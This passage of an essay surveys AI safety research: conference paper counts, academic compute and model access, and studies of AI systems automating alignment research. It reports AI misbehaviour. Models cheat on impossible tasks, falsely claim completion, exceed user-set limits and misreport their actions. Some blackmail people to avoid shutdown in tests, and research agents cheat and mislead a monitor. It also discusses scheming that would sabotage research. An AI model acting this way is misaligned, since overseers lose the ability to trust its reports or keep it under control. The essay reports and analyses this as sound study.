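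| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) | – |

The 2026 count leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The two counts agree closely, but they share three conferences, similar categories and models from the same developer, so they could also share mistakes.

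Silva and Oduro tested their labels more thoroughly. Their first pass kept any paper that might be about safety, and a second pass removed those for which safety was a side issue, which cut 3,172 candidates to 2,182. They then had a model from a different developer repeat both passes on samples. One of the researchers read the abstracts where the two models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases.

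Estimates of how much AI research is about safety depend heavily on the definition of safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counts research that is directly about making AI systems work as intended with few harmful side effects (*How we define AI safety*), which includes a lot of ordinary reliability work. The Observatory put safety at about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) found 1,178 papers on risk and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities, or about 12%.

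Most safety papers are not about alignment in the narrow sense. Interpretability is the largest category at the three machine-learning conferences, with 657 papers. Alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming and deception, and agent foundations (the theory of ideal agents) together have 682, about 1.2% of all accepted papers. Agent foundations has 27 papers in eight years. Conference counts miss preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work, so the true share may be higher.

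The growth weakens the argument from neglect but does not eliminate it. In 2014 Christiano estimated that there was at least a thousand times as much basic AI research as steering research. In 2026 ICLR and ICML accepted about eleven other papers for each safety paper. These ratios measure different things, because many safety papers would not count as steering research and many of the other papers do little for general capability.

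Academics who switch to safety still face a preference for quantitative measures. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people. They were mainly concerned with racial harm, and none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. But the small share of papers that study people also matters for scalable oversight, where researchers need to find out what a human supervisor can judge.

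### What academia contributes

Counting only papers about safety may miss useful work by academics who never mention it. In 2020 Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much of academic AI research helps with the control of advanced AI, whatever its authors had in mind. His formula for the relevant share is

*R* = *C* × *O* × *L* + *S* × *L*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R* | The share of academic AI work that helps with advanced AI |
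| *C* | The share of the work that is on capability |
| *O* | The share of capability work that also helps make current systems safe |
| *S* | The share of the work that is on the safety of current systems |
| *L* | The share of work on current safety that carries over to advanced AI |

Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He assumed that their relevant work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at advanced AI, but still concluded that academia contributed about as much, to within a factor of ten or so, as the dedicated safety community, which included MIRI and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Leech was confident that the academic contribution was notable, but warned readers not to trust the particular numbers.

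For example, with 90,000 academics and invented shares of *C* = 80%, *O* = 5%, *S* = 2% and *L* = 10%, the formula gives *R* = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 540 people's work. The 80% discount reduces this to the equivalent of 108 dedicated researchers. If the safety community has 100, the two groups contribute about equally.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought the dedicated community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the invented example, this would make academia's 540 people worth only about 43 dedicated researchers, a discount of 92%. Shlegeris believed that alignment needs people who concentrate on it. Leech had counted academia's better supply of senior researchers, who can train students, as an advantage. Shlegeris thought that most people doing safety research in universities had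 advisers without good ideas about the long-term problem. Leech replied that general AI research skill might carry over to alignment. He agreed that weighting by value was better than counting heads, and asked whether anyone had a review of contributions that would make it possible.

*L* appears in both parts of the formula, so if nothing learned from current systems carries over to advanced ones, the academic contribution is zero however many academics there are. Leech's estimate therefore depends on much the same assumption as Christiano's case for studying prosaic AI.

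Leech also expected academia's share to grow, and the conference records support this. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available had one. Much of the growth came from people outside the dedicated community, some of them in companies. The records can't be used to test Shlegeris's view, because a count gives the same weight to a paper that changes the field and one that nobody uses.

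### Computing power

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. It cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computation in training). Of those who answered, 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

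The gap has since grown on some measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that companies produced over 90% of notable models, and that developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold their training code and dataset sizes. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Even well-equipped universities are far behind. In the same week, Princeton announced plans to buy 300 Nvidia H100 GPUs and Meta announced plans to buy 350,000, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*.

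Four GPUs are still enough for some experiments. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, plus some for the data. A model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 64 gigabytes, and four H100s have 320 gigabytes in total. A model with 70 billion parameters needs more than 1,100 gigabytes, although some methods reduce this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did most of their weak-to-strong experiments with models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, so an academic could repeat much of that work, though not their later test on Claude Sonnet 4.

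Researchers with more computing power seem to get noticed more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. More computing power went with more citations and more national funding, but it had no strong link to whether researchers worked in academia or industry. This doesn't show that the extra GPUs caused the citations, since a successful group attracts both. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of leading conference papers on language processing, gives a similar caution in its title.

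### Access to the models

Researchers who can't train a powerful model may still be able to use one. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of academic access programmes on 19 September 2026. Ten of the 15 candidates met its criteria, and AI companies ran six of those ten. These included OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which gives credits, and an Anthropic plan that gives seats to scientific teams. Anthropic had announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for research groups. The NAIRR Pilot, another of the programmes, is public and allocates computing power.

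Lavinda had expected the programmes to contain many hidden requirements for universities, but two separate model-assisted readings found only three. Nine of the ten programmes stated clearly who could apply. The terms gave much less detail about what happened after an award. Six programmes didn't specify how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it. In eight or nine, depending on the reading, the terms didn't establish that a researcher could use the award as intended without her institution having to do anything. This figure is uncertain because it includes unclear cases and the two readings often differed on individual programmes.

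Lavinda also followed one award, a 25-seat workspace at a US university. The university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda, who led the project, asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data, and what approval they would need. Eighteen days later, the only response was an automatic ticket. This is one case, reported by the person who made the request, and the university may have been working on an answer, but it shows that a company can count 25 seats as awarded while a research team is still waiting for permission to use them.

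For alignment research, the kind of access matters as much as the amount. Credits and seats let an academic query a model as a black box, much as Christiano imagined, though without his guarantees. That is enough to test whether people can catch the model's mistakes. To study the calculations inside a model, she needs enough computing power to run it and access to its parameters, which usually means choosing a model whose developer has released them.

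### The doctoral student's choice

A prospective doctoral student in machine learning once asked online what to do if the degree required capability research. Someone replied that the student should at least make sure the research was unimportant. That reply started an argument about whether people who care about alignment should hold back from capability work while they train.

People who reject the advice to stay out of capability research say that it produces worse researchers. Most new ideas in machine learning fail, and students learn why by trying them. A student who never tests her ideas may also come to think that powerful AI is closer than it is, because she hasn't seen promising improvements fail. They add that one student's decision to stay out of capability research would barely delay advanced AI.

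People who defend the advice accept that she should build skills, but want her to avoid work that removes an obstacle to stronger AI. She can learn a lot by reproducing published results and testing where they break. They also reply that almost anyone's effect on alignment is close to zero too, so the two small effects should be compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability thesis has one chance in 10,000 of bringing dangerous AI forward by a month, and an alignment thesis has one chance in 10,000 of saving alignment researchers two months. The expected effects are about four minutes lost from the capability thesis and nine minutes gained from the alignment thesis.

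Both sides agree that most doctoral research adds little to frontier capability. Before large language models, for example, many students spent years tuning small networks for single language tasks, and that work mattered little once general models could do those tasks. The advice to avoid the critical path therefore rules out few thesis topics. It matters most to a student who wants to make large models cheaper to train, for instance by improving their architecture.

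80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* shows how widely informed people can disagree about whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that advances capability. The careers organisation asked 22 people, chosen partly for their range of views, and 11 answered. Their answers are opinions, and the group is too small and too deliberately varied to show how common each view is.

One of the eleven thought that most academic machine learning did not work on the obstacles to AGI, and told students "don't sweat it". Another thought the harm of bringing AGI closer completely outweighed benefits such as a better understanding of the field. A third thought publishing any capability advance was unacceptable. A fourth thought the line between capability and safety was too fuzzy to guide most decisions, and expected work that now looks like capability research to become part of safety.

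Another of the eleven warned that people who go into capability work may change their minds without ever hearing a good argument, because their friends and colleagues aren't worried. This could cancel the benefit of better training. Suppose a capability doctorate would make a student 10% more productive in ten later years of alignment work, so that she did the equivalent of eleven years' work. If there is a 20% chance that she never moves to alignment, she can expect to do 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 years' worth. An alignment doctorate that was certain to lead to the same career would give her ten.

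AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers mostly don't see capability and alignment work as mutually exclusive, and that they don't think their field is on track to solve alignment. The respondents already work in the field, so their experience is relevant, but they also have a motive to believe that their own work does little harm.

A student who finds something dangerous could choose not to publish it, as people on both sides of the argument recommend. She loses little if she was only practising, but much more if she needs three papers for her degree and the dangerous result is one of them. She would also have to keep quiet about it in talks and job interviews, where it might be the most impressive thing she has done. One of the eleven experts expected most groups that promise secrecy to keep publishing useful clues anyway, perhaps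 on the grounds that they need to attract good staff. A student who can foresee that a result would be harmful in other people's hands would usually do better to choose another project.

### Which of this work suits a university

Academics need almost no resources for some of the research that takes capability as given, but they can't do other parts of it without a company's help.

| Research | What it needs | Whether a typical academic has it |
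|---|---|---|
| Proofs about debate or ideal agents | Time and mathematical training | Yes |
| Small models supervising slightly larger ones | A few GPUs | Usually |
| People supervising a model on questions with known answers | Model credits, and money to pay participants and experts | With an award, if the university permits its use |
| Studying what happens inside a model | The model's parameters and enough memory to run it | For smaller released models |
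| Testing an alignment method in the training of the most capable models | A company's model, training code and computing power | Only by working with the company |

The access schemes of 2025 and 2026 help most with experiments on human supervision. These experiments also suit universities because they have experts in law, medicine and many other subjects who can judge the answers. Public computing allocations help people who train small models or study the internals of released ones. Neither kind of scheme lets academics test whether a method still works when a company trains its largest model, so the results that matter most for future systems are the hardest for them to get.

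Academics who want money specifically for safety research also have few funders to apply to. Among the safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences, 120 credited Open Philanthropy and 10 credited the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most common philanthropic funder. The count covers only a list of known safety funders, so it misses ordinary government grants.

Universities could also check other people's results, which often takes less computing power than producing them. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the field badly needs this. Ordinary AI research tries to show that a system can do something, usually on average, and 99.9% success may count as excellent. Alignment researchers need to show that a system won't do something even in the worst case, so they should study the remaining 0.1%.

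Navaie looked for five good practices in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers.

| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing remaining risks or limitations | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Disclosing methods and materials | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Reporting results completely | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Citing independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

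Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and a larger study with two coders was still in progress. If those papers were typical, though, independent verification is uncommon.

The proposed remedy is a code of eight principles, with a three-level scale that conferences, funders and laboratories could use to score papers. One principle requires independent verification, and another requires researchers to record their uncertainties in a structured way instead of mentioning limitations in a paragraph. The code also has four levels of disclosure, for cases where full openness would spread dangerous information or reveal a company's secrets. These levels could help the student with a dangerous result if her examiners gave her credit for work that only a few people were allowed to read. When Navaie tried the scoring scale on eight papers, agreement was good (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is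 chance). This makes the scale usable, but nobody has shown that papers with higher scores lead to safer systems.

Navaie recognises that anyone who adopts the code alone will be at a disadvantage. An academic who spends a year checking a rival's claim will have one paper, which reviewers may consider unoriginal, while her colleagues have three with better results. Conferences and funders could change this by requiring and funding independent checks of important safety claims. Universities would then have a reason to hire people who are good at finding out when a method doesn't work.

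## What capable systems now in use show

Two studies gave the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, research to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had it look for ways to train faults such as flattery and deception out of smaller models, and its best methods beat those of experienced safety researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked it to write two papers good enough for a leading conference. It ran hundreds of experiments without help, but both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and it finished each with more than half of its budget for AI use unspent.

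Keeping a paper to nine pages is much easier for people than improving on a specialist's training methods. In 2014 Christiano thought people probably wouldn't reproduce human abilities in AI within a few decades. Twelve years later, AI systems match some human abilities, exceed others and lack a few that look easy, so it is hard to say whether he was right.

### Uneven abilities

*The Steering Problem* assumed that capability would be more regular than it is in real models. In the paper, nobody can predict where the question-answering box will do worse than Hugh, an imagined human, but people can often predict this for a real model.

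Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conference AI finds suitable reviewers for 95% of papers and Hugh for 80%, but the AI keeps only 70% of sessions to time and Hugh keeps 98%. Anyone who knows this can predict where the AI will fall short, so it isn't Hugh-level. The programmers could compare it with a less able Hugh who also keeps only 70% of sessions to time, but a program that is only as useful as this Hugh may let three sessions in ten overrun. They could instead measure each ability separately, but they would then have to work out how the model's strengths and weaknesses combine on a question such as "Will attendees like this plan?", which depends on both reviewing and timekeeping.

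This weakens proposed solutions more than it weakens warnings. If a design is safe only when its parts are at least as good as Hugh at everything, nobody can rely on it when some parts are worse. But a program that raises its satisfaction score by refusing people who complain has the wrong goal, however reliable its forecasts are.

### Whether they are as useful as a willing human

According to Christiano, a capable, well-motivated person is so useful because she can work without supervision, produce results that nobody has to double-check, and work towards a goal that nobody has defined precisely.

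Current systems still depend on people to direct them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition, a person still has to turn a vague goal into a clear task first. OpenAI is working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

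People also have to check the results. Developers sometimes give a model impossible coding tasks to see whether it will say they can't be done. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Most real tasks are possible, so these figures don't show how often the models mislead people in ordinary use.

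OpenAI found related faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and it described what it had done less accurately. OpenAI shelved the release in September, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

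GPT-6.1 Astra was also less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. For example, if the chosen hotel is full, a lazy conference AI reports that there is no venue, while a persistent one might sign a contract with a more expensive hotel that nobody approved. The organisers want the AI to keep looking but ask before signing.

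This is the clearest recent sign that a system can become more capable without becoming better aligned. OpenAI also incurred an alignment tax by giving up a planned product. But the press accounts give no measurements, and all rely on one *Wall Street Journal* report about the company's internal tests. OpenAI still has to find out what made the model worse.

In several other incidents in 2026, AI agents went outside the limits that their developers had set.

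### Why some researchers have become less worried

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, was nervous in early 2025. Developers had begun to train language models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, and early results looked bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 often deceived people. Leike wrote a worried memo to his colleagues. By January 2026, when he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

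His main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI puts the model under test into a scenario, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. Anthropic's models improved on these audits from May to September 2025 and again by November. OpenAI's and Google's also improved, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's best.

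One objection is that a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic looked for such recognition inside Claude Opus 4.5 and removed a set of training data that was making the model much more aware of being tested. Afterwards the model was less aware and behaved better. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and he doesn't claim to know how far test awareness affects other companies' models.

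Simple remedies also worked better than he had feared. Anthropic added some examples and prompts to its models' training to stop behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid shutdown. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such behaviour in Anthropic's tests has been essentially zero.

Some people have changed their plans or their estimates of the danger. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

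Garriga-Alonso gives two reasons. The first, much like Beren Millidge's, is that language models pick up human values from ordinary text. The organisers in the conference example could never list all their requirements, but they don't have to, because the AI has read about thousands of conferences. The second is that models have improved gradually, and developers have had many chances to make mistakes and correct them.

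An AI that knows what people want might still not act on it, and gradual progress helps only while people can correct mistakes. Leike accepts this limit, and writes that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks that people find hard to judge and made little progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that simple oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but he thinks many things will start to fail once models are far beyond human ability.

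Others who see the same progress remain more worried than Dalrymple. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. An Anthropic researcher considers most current models pretty well aligned but titled an essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Dalrymple's revision dates from the start of 2026, before that summer's incidents and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra.

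### Handing the research to the AI

If capable systems exist and behave fairly well, people could have them do the alignment research. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope AI systems that improve other AI systems will find a breakthrough in safety. This strategy also takes capability as given, both in the system that people have to align and in the tool they use to align it.

Leike argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could still understand the model's work because it would be in their own field and at about their own level. He reasons that if humans could eventually align a superintelligence, a model with the same skills could too.

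In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses Leike's name for this model, an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product that a start-up builds first. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans can build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they can also build an alignment MVP, and may then finish sooner with its help. If they can build only the alignment MVP, it may be their only way to get to an aligned superintelligence. He also thinks they may not have time to do without one, because alignment research will fall behind if AI systems speed up capability research while alignment research still depends on a small number of slow humans.

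This is a strong argument for trying, but it concerns what people could do if they built the right model. They might instead build a misaligned AI researcher and trust it. Carlsmith's three conditions for avoiding this concern evaluation, scheming and resources.

People have to be able to evaluate the research, which is easiest when there is a number to improve, such as how often jailbreaks work on a model. Evaluation is harder in ordinary science, where researchers have to interpret experiments, but others can test the interpretation with further experiments. It is hardest for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as deciding whether a plan for controlling a superintelligence is sound, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing.

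He would therefore automate experimental work first and use it to find better ways to evaluate the rest. For instance, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then have physicists who don't know string theory try to reproduce those results with the model's help. Experimenters could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and check which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

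The AI must also not be scheming, or secretly working to gain power. A schemer could sabotage the research or do it badly on purpose. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code, where a review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden. People could hope that scheming doesn't arise, find and remove it, or try to get good research out of an AI that schemes, the last of which he finds frightening.

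Finally, people need enough time, computing power, staff and examples of good alignment research. Such examples are scarce because the field is young. Carlsmith has no clever way to meet these needs. A company that can automate the research may still fail if it allows only a month for the work, so the strategy depends partly on the restraint he recommends elsewhere.

Automating alignment research also greatly advances AI capabilities as a side effect. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to make progress on both deep learning and alignment, and a system that can run experiments in one field can usually run them in the other.

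### Ten faults with a score

Chen and colleagues tested the easiest case, in which the researcher has a number to improve. They chose ten well-known faults and, for each, a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
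| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
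| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of the goal instead of the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results on a forum. Each method had about half an hour of training on one GPU. The agents weren't allowed to use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

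For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the untrained model's score, *s* is its score after training, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their results. Results of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.2, so a method had to do reasonably well on every test to get a high overall score.

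Chen and colleagues also checked that a method hadn't simply made the model less capable. They measured general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's. This allows some loss, since a trained model that scored 56.5%, give or take 2 points, would pass if the original scored 60%, give or take 2. The intervals overlap between 58% and 58.5%. The check also can't detect harm to abilities it doesn't measure, such as long-term planning.

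For all ten faults, the top method improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is a better result than that of Wen, Qiu and colleagues, whose automated method for weak-to-strong training barely helped a much larger model, although 4.7 times is a modest increase. In open-ended audits, where another AI tested the model in conversations of one, three or five turns, models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

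For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. Each person had published on at least one of the ten faults and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

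The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues say, because the agents could test their ideas and try again, while the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. But the agents were cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

The monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Some disguised forbidden training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. The monitor may have missed other cases, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating.

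In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 examples, it raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65% in about 60 hours. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit directly, so the score probably overstates how close the early version is to the released model in other situations.

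All of this depended on tests that people had already built. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or very rare fault has no test, and that they didn't check whether the improvements survive heavy training on other tasks. Two of them work at Anthropic, one as a research fellow, and the automated researchers were Anthropic models.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues, most of them outside the AI companies, studied research that has no score to improve. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and access to GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

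They rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 and the other 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had chosen sensible hypotheses, similar to those the authors had started with, but gave up on them after small tests on hand-picked or made-up data. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

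Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and noticed many of the same problems. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't change the research. They did report their results honestly, and they dropped more exciting claims when the evidence went against those claims. They also completed all the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

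Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But the faults were large enough that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the results. Differences in the agents' software and instructions may explain some of the contrast. The larger difference is probably that Chen's agents learned whether a method worked soon after trying it, whereas Kirgis's had to decide what would count as an answer. Carlsmith predicted that the second kind of task would be harder.

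### Mistakes that nobody notices

The authors who reviewed Kirgis's papers could easily tell that they were bad. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about research whose mistakes people can't see. They imagine a series of AI agents in which each helps people judge whether the next is safe. They argue that even if no agent is scheming, people could end up confident that a dangerous system is safe.

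Researchers can't measure alignment directly by giving an AI the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results show. If people's judgment is consistently flawed, an AI that learns from their approval will make the mistakes they are least likely to notice. Researchers also have to combine the results of many tests. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all three one time in a thousand, but if they share a blind spot, it could pass all three one time in ten. Tests produced by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share a blind spot, because the copies have the same training.

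Leike suggests asking models to replicate important results many times. This would catch accidents, but not a mistake that every copy makes. He argues more convincingly that people can gain a lot without handing over the hardest judgments. He says such judgments take up only a small part of his team's time, so researchers could get much more done if AI did all the engineering and they kept those decisions. Chen and Kirgis both give some support to this division of labour. The division becomes harder to maintain if the AI's experiments become too numerous or complicated for people to judge, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

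### What this means for earlier research

Automated researchers make earlier work on defining tests more valuable, because they can improve a method only if somebody has defined what counts as improvement. Burns and colleagues did this with a metric called "performance gap recovered". A researcher who turned a vague worry into a good test in 2023 may have done more for alignment than one who found a slightly better training method, since an AI can now search for such methods at $4 an hour.

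The older methods may still be useful. Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human idea to start from and found that it didn't help, but all the agents had already read a survey of human research. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is weak evidence, but it suggests the agents were building on earlier work.

Theory is harder to assess. Real models don't provide Christiano's guarantees, though some of his examples are less troubling now that models understand ordinary requests. But his question about what an AI knows and doesn't report becomes more pressing when that AI is also doing the safety research. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog argues that people should ideally be able to tell whether a model is aligned before they depend on it for research. A misaligned model may sabotage their work unnoticed,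 and if they do detect the misalignment, they lose the use of their best tool. Telling whether a model is aligned is part of the research Soares called critical, because people can't safely leave it to the model they are trying to judge.

These conclusions rest on very few systems. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and much of it from tests that the companies ran on their own models and chose to publish. The models are also similar, since developers trained all of them on large amounts of human text and then by reinforcement learning. Success with a simple remedy on five of them is therefore much weaker evidence than success on five unrelated kinds of AI. A good record may not last even within one model family. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority.
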